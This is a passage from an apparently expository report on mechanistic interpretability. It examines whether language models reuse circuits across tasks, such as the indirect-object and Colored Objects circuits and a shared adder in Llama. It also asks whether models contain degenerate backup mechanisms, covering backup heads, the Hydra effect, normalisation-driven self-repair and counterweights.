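In one experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. It learned a separate adder for each sum, although it could have sent both pairs through the same one. With only the weights in the mask for a + b, the network got that sum right every time, but its accuracy on c + d fell to 1%, the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers removed only those weights, a feedforward network still got c + d right 94% of the time. A recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, gave the same result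 even when it received the pairs one after the other.

A second experiment used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, with an extra input to select the operation. Here the network did share weights, mostly in its first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were similar. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both perform the calculation and route the data to it. Learning addition twice may be easier than learning to route both pairs of numbers to one place.

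A transformer's attention heads move information between positions, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. This gives the transformer some built-in routing but doesn't guarantee reuse. Csordás and colleagues tested transformers on SCAN, a dataset of simple text commands, and found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations.

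Their study also defines two measures of overlap. For circuits A and B, *intersection over union* (IoU, also called the Jaccard index) and *intersection over minimum* (IoMin) are

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The choice between IoU and IoMin matters when the circuits differ in size. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of the addition weights, the IoU would have been only 26% (1/3.8), while the IoMin would have been 100%.

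### The indirect-object circuit and a second task

In the founding study of reuse in language models, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each.

The first task is indirect-object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a kite to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task in the smaller GPT-2 Small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Leaving aside the backup heads that can replace some of its parts, it works as follows:

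1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to write a signal at the last position, which tells later heads not to attend to "Tom".
3. Mover heads attend to names and raise the score of whichever word they attend to. With "Tom" inhibited, they attend mostly to "Anna".

There is also a negative mover head, which lowers the score of the word it attends to. In GPT-2 Medium it attends to the second "Tom" and contributes more than any other head to the model's preference for the right name.

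The second task is Colored Objects. The prompt contains one solved example and then a new question, which might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and ask for the colour of the pencil. Duplicate-token and induction heads again detect a repeated word, this time "pencil". Three *content gatherer* heads then bring information about the question to the last position, and mover heads copy one of the colours. Both circuits use a repetition to decide what to copy, but the repeated word is the one to avoid in the indirect-object task, whereas in Colored Objects it identifies the object whose colour the model should give.

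Merullo and colleagues identified these heads by path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component, so it doesn't reveal whether a head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching lets the change reach only chosen components and holds the others at their original values. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the answers' scores, and found the movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the movers attend, and finally for heads that supply information to that second group.

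The analysis kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits share 25 heads. Another four belong only to the indirect-object circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three belong only to the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). The circuits therefore share 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, an intersection over union (IoU) of 78%.

### How much overlap to expect

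The indirect-object circuit therefore has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads on average (29 × 28/384 ≈ 2.1). The two circuits share 25, about twelve times as many.

This baseline is easy to beat, however, because real circuits are not random draws. Both circuits need heads that write directly to the output, and such heads are more likely to be in late layers. Both tasks also use prompts that contain a repeated word and the answer. If only 60 heads in the model mattered for tasks of this kind, two random sets drawn from those 60 would already share 13 or 14 heads.

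Two other tasks provide a better comparison. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits for completing a war's end year so that it is later than the start year, and for naming a country's capital. The table counts only the attention heads in each circuit.

| Pair of tasks | Heads in each circuit | Shared | Expected from random draws | IoU | IoMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Colored Objects | 29, 28 | 25 | 2.1 | 78% | 89% |
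| Indirect object, later year | 29, 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 9% | 33% |
| Colored Objects, later year | 28, 9 | 4 | 0.7 | 12% | 44% |
| Indirect object, capitals | 29, 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 13% | 57% |
| Colored Objects, capitals | 28, 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 13% | 57% |

Merullo and colleagues give lower percentages for the last four pairs, between 17% and 25%, because they divide by all the components in the smaller circuit, including MLP layers. But they counted only heads in the first two circuits, so no MLP layer could count as shared.

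The first pair of tasks stands out on either measure. Still, over half of the heads that name capitals also belong to the indirect-object circuit, which suggests that some heads are useful in a wide range of tasks. This makes the 78% weaker evidence that the first pair of tasks is specially related, but it doesn't count against the claim that GPT-2 Medium reuses components, because a head that serves four tasks is a better example of reuse than one that serves two.

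The 78% also can't be used to estimate how common such overlap is, because Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects for a strategy that looked similar to the one in the indirect-object circuit. In preliminary work on tasks without that similarity, they had found almost no overlap.

The overlap also did not persist in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the indirect-object task also behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects, though they were not among the top ten for that task. Comparing top-ten lists can therefore miss a head that does the same work in both tasks but matters much more in one.

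### Testing a prediction about the mover heads

GPT-2 Medium always ranks the right name above the wrong one in the indirect-object task, but it gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. It always answers with one of the three colours in the question, so guessing among them would score 33%. The mover heads apparently copy a colour, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads could prevent this, but here they spread their attention over all the colours and give no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns may reach the inhibition heads too late.

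They therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours. In the question about the blue pencil, each head would give half its attention to "black" and half to "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. Changing the negative mover alone gave 78.1%, but that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The more informative result is the 81.5% from changing only the inhibition heads. In the indirect-object circuit, these heads act mainly by redirecting the movers. If they do the same in Colored Objects, changing them should make the movers attend less to the wrong colours. The movers' attention to those colours fell by 8.7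 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

A description of the mover heads based on sentences about people correctly predicted their behaviour in questions about coloured objects. This is much better evidence than the overlap that these heads work the same way in both tasks. The experiment is weaker evidence about the inhibition heads, because GPT-2 Medium doesn't normally use them to solve Colored Objects, and patching them out slightly improved its performance. For these heads, the experiment shows only that the model could reuse them in that task.

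### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared operation in greater detail, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. It does not move six steps round from August, even though earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle. The model uses the same adder for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

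The adder represents numbers on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to the 12 months or 7 weekdays. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 is at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle with period 20 all four are at different points. The short periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. Ablating the two neurons for period 2, which track whether the sum is odd or even, made the model more likely to give an answer off by one.

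Feucht and colleagues searched separately in each task for the part of the activation that carries the answer, and then moved it between tasks. When they took it from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The transplant worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. They also did the reverse, moving it from months into sums. March can be the answer to a month question whose sum is 3 or 15, and after the transplant the model output 3 in the first case and 15 in the second. The two cases would have looked the same if the model had been moving round a circle of months. (It sometimes output 103 or 115, perhaps because sums about months never need a hundreds digit.) Even when the transplant came from a month question that the model had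 got wrong, the model gave the right sum 63% of the time.

Most of this addition takes place in 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The researchers chose neurons whose output lies largely in the part of the activation that carries the answer, which gave 28 for ordinary addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. The 28 include every neuron in the three smaller sets except one in the hours set. Ablating the 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced accuracy only to 86%. Most of that drop was on sums of two large numbers, so the list probably omits some neurons with long periods.

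In the terminology used here, the 28 neurons are only part of a circuit, although Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call them "a circuit of just 28 neurons". The neurons don't suffice for any of the tasks, because attention heads have to bring them the numbers and later layers have to turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that last step, and they studied only one model.

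Still, this is a particularly clear case of reuse, because the shared mechanism is precise enough to predict the results of a transplant. The neurons compute the same thing across tasks but take in the numbers differently. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading. For ordinary sums, all 28 mix both numbers in both readings.

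### Does overlap predict success?

A model that solves one kind of problem well should do better on a related kind if it uses the same circuit for both. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 13 models with addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

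To find the circuits, they scored each MLP neuron by how much it favours the model's answer to a problem x over its answer to x′, the same problem with plus and minus swapped:

score_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) × ∂M/∂a_i

Here a_i is the neuron's activation and M measures the preference for the answer to x. The formula estimates the effect of patching each neuron without a separate run for each one. The top 1% of neurons in each format count as that format's circuit.

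The circuit for digits had an average IoU of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian, all well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the neurons. An IoU of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the trend for Italian (r = 0.47) was not statistically significant.

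With only 13 models, other explanations are possible. A model trained on more Spanish might read Spanish number words better and also happen to have more overlap. The results for individual problems partly address this, because they compare problems within one model and one language. When the model made little use of the digit circuit on a problem, it almost always got the answer wrong, so using the circuit seems close to necessary for success. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed, so using the circuit clearly isn't sufficient.

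Part of the low overlap for Italian may come from the models' mistakes. De Varda and colleagues located each circuit from the model's own answers, and most of the Italian answers were wrong. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B, they used samples in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The circuit from each format then predicted accuracy in all the others. They note, however, that finding shared neurons does not show what those neurons compute, and that they have no theory of why overlap predicts success.

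Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether a model reuses the same components for artificial prompts and ordinary language. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C in different proportions and measured how the counts affected its preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no", neither of which was correct. They selected eight heads responsible for the effect. The model then read sixteen short reports, such as that an item is open or that it is not closed, and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating the same number of random heads from each layer lowered it by 0.8.

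Matching the layers makes this a stricter baseline than drawing from the whole model, but it doesn't establish what the heads do. They may weigh evidence in both tasks, or merely help the model choose between "yes" and "no", which both tasks require. Either would be reuse, but of different mechanisms. The heads also seem to depend on the form of the prompt. Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one ordering of the letters and tested them on another by patching. The heads' recovery scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than not patching the model.

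### One task or two?

One could object that Merullo and colleagues did not find reuse, because both of their tasks require the model to choose among options listed in the prompt. If that makes them the same task, then they found one circuit for one task, which needs no further explanation.

But "choose among the listed options" doesn't specify which option is right. A task, as defined earlier, needs a rule for the correct output, and these two tasks have different rules. The right name is the one that the text doesn't repeat. That rule would not pick out a colour in the question about the pencil, the necklace and the lighter, because each colour appears there once. GPT-2 Medium also performs differently on the two tasks, with a perfect score on one and half of its answers wrong on the other.

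The objection still has some force, because researchers can always combine two tasks into one by writing a longer rule. They can also split one task in two, for instance by treating sentences about Anna and sentences about Tom separately, and then claim that one circuit serves both. They can avoid this by defining their tasks before they look for circuits. It also helps if a model could plausibly learn one task without the other, because otherwise reuse is to be expected.

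By this standard, months and ordinary sums are clearly two tasks, because the answer to one is a month and the answer to the other is a number, and a separate mechanism for months was expected. Problems written in digits and in Italian could be called one task in two formats, since the rule is the same and only the notation changes. But a median accuracy of 87.4% in digits and 6.8% in Italian shows that a model can learn to solve the problems in digits without learning to solve them in Italian. It seems reasonable to count them as two tasks, as long as one says that they differ only in how the problem is written.

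### The same head with different signals

A head that appears in two circuits may do different things in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found such a difference within a single task. They compared two orders of names in indirect-object sentences. The right answer is the first name in ABBA sentences, such as "Anna and Tom … Tom gave a kite to", and the second name in BABA sentences, such as "Tom and Anna … Tom gave a kite to".

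Their method traces why a head attends to one position from another. If the residual streams at the two positions are x and y, the attention score before normalisation is xᵀΩy, where Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. One can split this score into separate channels:

xᵀΩy = Σ σ_k (x·u_k)(v_k·y)

Each channel k compares direction u_k at the first position with direction v_k at the second. Earlier components influence the head by writing along these directions. The method removes their contributions, largest first, until the head stops attending to the chosen word. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the attention.

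In GPT-2 Small, a mover head in layer 9 copies the right name whether that name comes first or second, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the mover head responds to that mark. When the answer comes first, this would pick the wrong name, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. An AI model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive rather than conclusive. The researchers measured the difference between the signals directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the descriptions.

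The multilingual model mGPT reused many of the same components across the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. The signals between these components grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Whether the mover head has one mechanism or two depends on how its function is described. An attention head selects a position and copies information from it. The mover head copies in the same way under both name orders. Its selection is the same only in the weak sense that one matrix does the matching, since the head matches on different properties in each case. The head is reused if a researcher describes it as "copies the selected name", but the evidence supports two mechanisms if the description has to include how the head selects the name.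 For most purposes, it is best to say which step is shared.

The copying step can raise the same problem. In the capitals task, four of the mover heads attend to the word "France" but raise the score of "Paris". Earlier MLP layers have added information about the country at that position, and the heads extract part of it. "Copies the attended word" therefore describes what the heads do with names and colours, but including capitals requires a broader description, such as "moves information from the attended position to the output".

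Csordás and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2020, when they chose to mask weights instead of units. They argued that two computations can pass through the same unit while using different weights, in which case the unit does little more than carry signals. Similarly, two tasks could use entirely different channels inside the same attention head, and a count of shared heads would still include this as reuse. Franco and colleagues cite work by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, who found that one head can carry out several independent computations at once.

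### How a single extraction can mislead

These cases suggest that counting shared heads tends to overstate reuse. The choice of cut-off can also inflate the estimate. Merullo and colleagues chose the top 2% after identifying both circuits, because it was the smallest cut-off that contained the components of both. A different cut-off might give a different percentage. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) avoids relying on one cut-off by comparing the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems across a range of circuit sizes. The overlap is greatest for a compact group of top-ranked neurons and falls as the circuits grow. With random rankings it would rise steadily, so the pattern points to a shared core plus neurons specific to each format.

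Noise in the search for circuits, by contrast, makes reuse look rarer than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search several times on the same kind of input and got different circuits each time. If two searches on one task agree on only 60% of the components, an overlap of 50% between two tasks is close to the highest one could expect. Without repeated searches, a researcher can't tell whether a given overlap is high or low. Merullo and colleagues report one circuit for each task, so their 78% overlap can be compared with a baseline from the other tasks, but not with the overlap between repeated searches on the same task.

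Another approach ignores overlap and tests whether the circuit for one task can perform another. Its results can disagree with those from measuring overlap. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a comparison of a circuit for parsing arithmetic expressions with one for parsing sentences. These circuits sometimes look similar in their components, but neither can do the other's task. The study concludes that arithmetic and purely linguistic tasks generally rely on separate circuits.

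However, this test is too strict for component reuse. The Colored Objects circuit has no inhibition heads, so it might well fail on sentences about Anna and Tom even if all 25 shared heads did the same thing in both tasks. One could test the components themselves by transplanting a shared component's output from one task into the other and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Feucht and colleagues' transplants come close to this for the adder in Llama. Merullo and colleagues tested a prediction about the mover heads by changing the heads that guide them, but they report no transplant between their two tasks.

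## Many circuits, one behaviour: degeneracy inside one network

Several triplets of DNA bases can specify the same amino acid. Biologists call this degeneracy. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define it as the ability of structurally different elements to "perform the same function or yield the same output", and argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations.

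For a neural network, the elements are circuits and the output is a behaviour. The definition then becomes three conditions:

1. The circuits differ in structure.
2. They yield the same behaviour.
3. Each suffices for the behaviour without the others.

Edelman and Gally leave the sufficiency condition implicit, but a circuit that does only half of a job doesn't perform it. The circuits must also belong to the same network, which distinguishes this case from parameter degeneracy, where separately trained networks reach the same behaviour with different weights.

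Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat that has sails and oars with a boat that has two engines. Either boat can lose one means of propulsion and keep moving, but if the wind drops, the oars still work, whereas dirty fuel would stop both engines. More generally, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) note in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* that structurally different elements may produce different outputs in other contexts. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, conclude that one must observe a system in more than one context to tell degeneracy from redundancy. Confusingly, some biologists call degeneracy "partial redundancy", as Stöber, Batulin and colleagues (2022) mention in *Degeneracy in epilepsy*.

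It is also unclear what counts as a difference in structure. Paclet and Duprat point out that no two sets of biological parameters are numerically identical, so on a strict reading almost everything differs from everything else. The same is true of attention heads, since each has its own weights. Paclet and Duprat also use an example from a 2024 review, in which a neuron has four inputs. If each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire, the review calls the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and of unequal strength, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. The input cells are the same in both cases, so whether the structure differs depends on whether we count connection strength as part of it. Paclet and Duprat avoid the problem by comparing what the elements do. By this test, two attention heads differ if the same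 input can make them behave differently.

### Backup heads

In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a kite to" by copying "Anna". When Wang and colleagues knocked out these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to copy it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) calls these other heads backup name movers and includes them in the circuit.

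*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that the backups are hard to find in an intact model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, including three primary name movers and eight documented backups. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Ranking them by how much their importance grows after the three primary movers are removed raises the figure to 94%. Similarly, ablating Q in the toy network had no effect on task 1 until P was removed.

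This shows that the backup heads matter once the primary movers are gone, but not that they suffice. Copying is only the last step of the task. The backup heads also need information about which name the sentence repeats, and this presumably comes from the same duplicate-token and inhibition heads that supply the primary movers. The two candidate circuits would then differ only in the heads that copy. A researcher could test whether each circuit is faithful on its own. If both are, the behaviour has two sufficient circuits, but only the copying step has an alternative, so ablating the inhibition heads would damage both circuits.

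The backups are harder to classify as degenerate or merely redundant, because a backup head that copies "Anna" seems to do just what the original head did. The heads do behave differently in the intact model, where only the primary movers copy the name, but their mechanisms could still be identical. For example, two identical heads in successive layers could each copy a name unless the residual stream already contains a strong signal for it. Normally only the earlier head would copy the name, but if a researcher ablated that head, the later one would take over. These heads would be redundant, because they would behave differently only when their inputs differed.

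One way to apply Paclet and Duprat's criterion is to test the heads on other tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, mover heads copy colours as well as names and help to name capitals. If the primary movers in GPT-2 Small also did this, a researcher could ablate them on each task and see whether the backups took over. If the backups replaced them on every task, redundancy would be the better description. If the backups could copy names but not colours, even when they received the same kind of signal about what to copy, the two sets of heads would be degenerate with respect to names.

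### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score, or logit, of the word the model ranks first. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with values from other prompts and let the change spread through the later layers.

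For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more than usual. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the later MLP layers lower the score of the top-ranked word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

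Only the attention response looks like a second circuit. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to the score of "baseball", and a later MLP layer subtracts 70% of whatever the attention layer added. The intact score is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If a researcher ablates the attention layer, both contributions disappear and the score falls to 0. The drop is 1.5 instead of 5, so the network appears to have restored 70% of the loss, although no remaining component adds to the score of "baseball".

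When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. But almost all of this compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the score less than they had before the ablation. When an earlier layer was ablated, attention layers contributed a larger share of the compensation, but the compensation tracked the loss less closely.

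The attention response probably meets the structural condition, since a different layer takes over. Whether it meets the sufficiency condition depends on how much recovery one requires, because compensation was on average smaller than the loss for every layer after the thirteenth. McGrath and colleagues also worked with whole layers instead of heads. They leave open what the compensating layer responds to and whether it replaces any other information the ablated layer would have supplied, so they have not yet shown that the response is a second circuit.

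Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout and the model still shows the backup effect, so dropout isn't necessary, though it could strengthen the effect in other models. McGrath and colleagues find it surprising that a network would use parameters to survive an ablation, which never happens in normal use. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with damage.

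### Recovery without a second circuit

Part of a lost score can return without any change in the other components' outputs. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores for the next word, it normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. In a simple version called RMSNorm, the final score of a word is

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n)/σ

where each c is one component's contribution to the word and σ is the root mean square of the numbers in the stream. Suppose a head supplies 2 of the 10 units in favour of the right word, and σ is 2. The score is 5. Without the head, 8 units remain, which would give a score of 4 if σ stayed the same. But removing the head may also shrink the stream. If σ falls to 1.7, the score is 4.7, and if it falls below 1.6, the score is higher than it was before the ablation.

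Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model in which the heads and MLP neurons of a layer read the same input in parallel. No other component received the changed output, so any recovery had to come from normalisation. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes increased the model's preference for the right token, even though the head had been contributing to that preference.

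Recovery by rescaling does not involve a second circuit. The remaining components produce exactly what they produced before, and dividing every score by the same positive number can't change how the scores rank. (Some models add a fixed bias after normalising, which complicates this slightly.) Rescaling can therefore restore the margin by which the right answer wins, but it can't make a losing answer win. If the model still gives the right answer after the ablation, the remaining components must already have favoured it, which would be evidence for a second circuit whether or not rescaling occurred.

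*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates rescaling from other kinds of repair. If D is what the ablated heads contributed to the right answer's margin in the intact model, then

change in margin = −D + R + B + N

Here N is the effect of normalisation. R, the release term, comes from heads that lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, but lower it less when the prediction weakens. B, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, B supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more ablated, B was at least twice as large as R.

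The backup response could be positive even without a backup circuit. It includes unablated heads of the same type as the ablated ones, and it would also include MLP layers that subtract less, as they did in the Chinchilla model.

The same study found that repair also happens when heads are weakened but not removed. The researchers stored the weights of chosen heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads still worked but contributed less, and the rest of the network partly made up the difference.

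### A backup, or a brake that eases?

An ablation compares a network with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on when the component disappears from a part that was responding to it all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*) tried to tell the two apart by gradually weakening a signal. They argue that researchers have mistaken parts that were already responding for backups that switch on.

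Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to different doses, λ. The core has its normal activation at λ = 1 and the activation from the partner statement at λ = −1. At λ = 0, it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model has read.

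At each dose, they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict. Each contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could affect. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. As the core's signal weakens, a counterweight opposes the right verdict less and may eventually support it. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of their variance, depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

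This could explain why networks can appear to compensate for ablation even if they never underwent it in training. A counterweight might do something useful in the intact network, and its response to an ablation would be a side effect. For example, Wang and colleagues speculate that heads which lower the score of the right name make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers its training loss when it is wrong.

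A straight line does not rule out a second circuit, however. The table gives the contributions of three imaginary components.

| Dose λ | Pure brake (own = 0, γ = −2) | Gradual backup (own = 2, γ = −2) | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (no signal from the core) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A comparison of only the top and bottom rows would show every component contributing 2 more after the intervention. The middle row distinguishes the switch from the components with straight lines. The gradual backup and the pure brake have the same slope, but only the gradual backup supports the right verdict when the core carries no signal, so it must get its information by another route. Whether a counterweight could belong to a second circuit therefore depends on its intercept, "own", not its slope. The gradual backup also fits the original description of a backup head,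 because it contributes nothing in the intact model and takes over when the usual source is gone.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation. This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a head's output with zeros can shrink the residual stream, while setting a neuron to its value on another statement may not. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false verdicts in the four larger models, and chose neurons and directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks.

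### Two pathways that add 36 and 59

Queloz and Beckmann use the term *polyphony* for a model's reliance on many mechanisms of uneven reliability, and distinguish two forms. Polyphony is *compositional* when several pathways have to work together because none is enough alone. It is *realisational* when more than one circuit can perform the task, so that the others can take over if a researcher suppresses one. Only realisational polyphony is degeneracy, and only if the circuits aren't copies of one another. A model can show both forms on one task if it has several circuits for the task, each made up of pathways that depend on one another.

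Queloz and Beckmann illustrate compositional polyphony with how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. According to a 2025 study they describe, by Lindsey and colleagues, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

Neither pathway can produce the answer alone, so this isn't degeneracy, even though two different pathways lead to one answer. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, and 18 numbers in that range end in 5. An estimate of about 92 doesn't distinguish 95 from 91 or 94. Combining the two works only if the estimate is close enough. If it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model would presumably give the wrong answer.

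The two pathways differ in structure, but each produces a different part of the result, so the model needs both to add. They resemble P and R in the toy network's second task, which also needed both. The addition would be degenerate if the model could also get 95 another way, such as by recalling a stored answer to this sum.

Another of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is harder to classify. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly through features for Texas and partly through a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Queloz and Beckmann treat these as pathways within one circuit. But if each route could produce "Austin" on its own, the model would have two sufficient circuits. Suppressing each route in turn would test this.

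Queloz and Beckmann also place backup heads and the Hydra effect within a single circuit, although their criterion for realisational polyphony is the ability to take over. Whether this is one circuit or several depends on how one draws the circuit. A circuit that includes both the primary movers and the backups may contain parts it doesn't need. Under this report's definition of degeneracy, which counts only circuits without unnecessary components, the two sets of heads would belong to separate circuits if each set were enough on its own. Queloz and Beckmann's main evidence for realisational polyphony is that repeated searches found many circuits with little overlap for the same task.

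### Components that each predict the answer

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found components that, unlike the addition pathways, each favour a complete answer. They tested seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on closing the parentheses in lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose the right token. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two, but the GPT-2 models were always wrong when it was four.

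Rai and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn the residual stream into token scores, then checked whether the right token scored highest among the four. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 attention heads scored the right token highest at least 70% of the time for at least one number of parentheses. Only head 0 in layer 30 did so for all four numbers. It was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

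Most components were much less selective. For example, a neuron in layer 19 promoted the tokens for three and four parentheses together. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models had reliable components but that unreliable ones often outweighed them. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by factors between 1.1 and 2. In some models, accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%.

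Reasonable evidence suggests that some of these components work differently. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b attends mainly to the name of the first function that the code has not yet closed, while head 16 in the same layer attends to an open parenthesis. Code with open parentheses but no function names might affect only one of them. The heads also meet the condition of producing the same behaviour, at least in that they favour the same token on the same lines of code.

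But the experiment doesn't show that either head is enough on its own. Rai and colleagues compared only four tokens, and the right one could score higher than the other three without scoring higher than the rest of the model's vocabulary. They also read each head's output while the rest of the network was running. The two heads might depend on the same earlier components to count open parentheses. If so, the network would have one counting mechanism that affects the output through two heads. Multiplying the outputs of reliable components doesn't rule this out, because the earlier components were still working. To establish degeneracy, a researcher would have to trace the components that each head depends on and check whether the model can still close the parentheses with only one of those circuits intact.

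## Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one?

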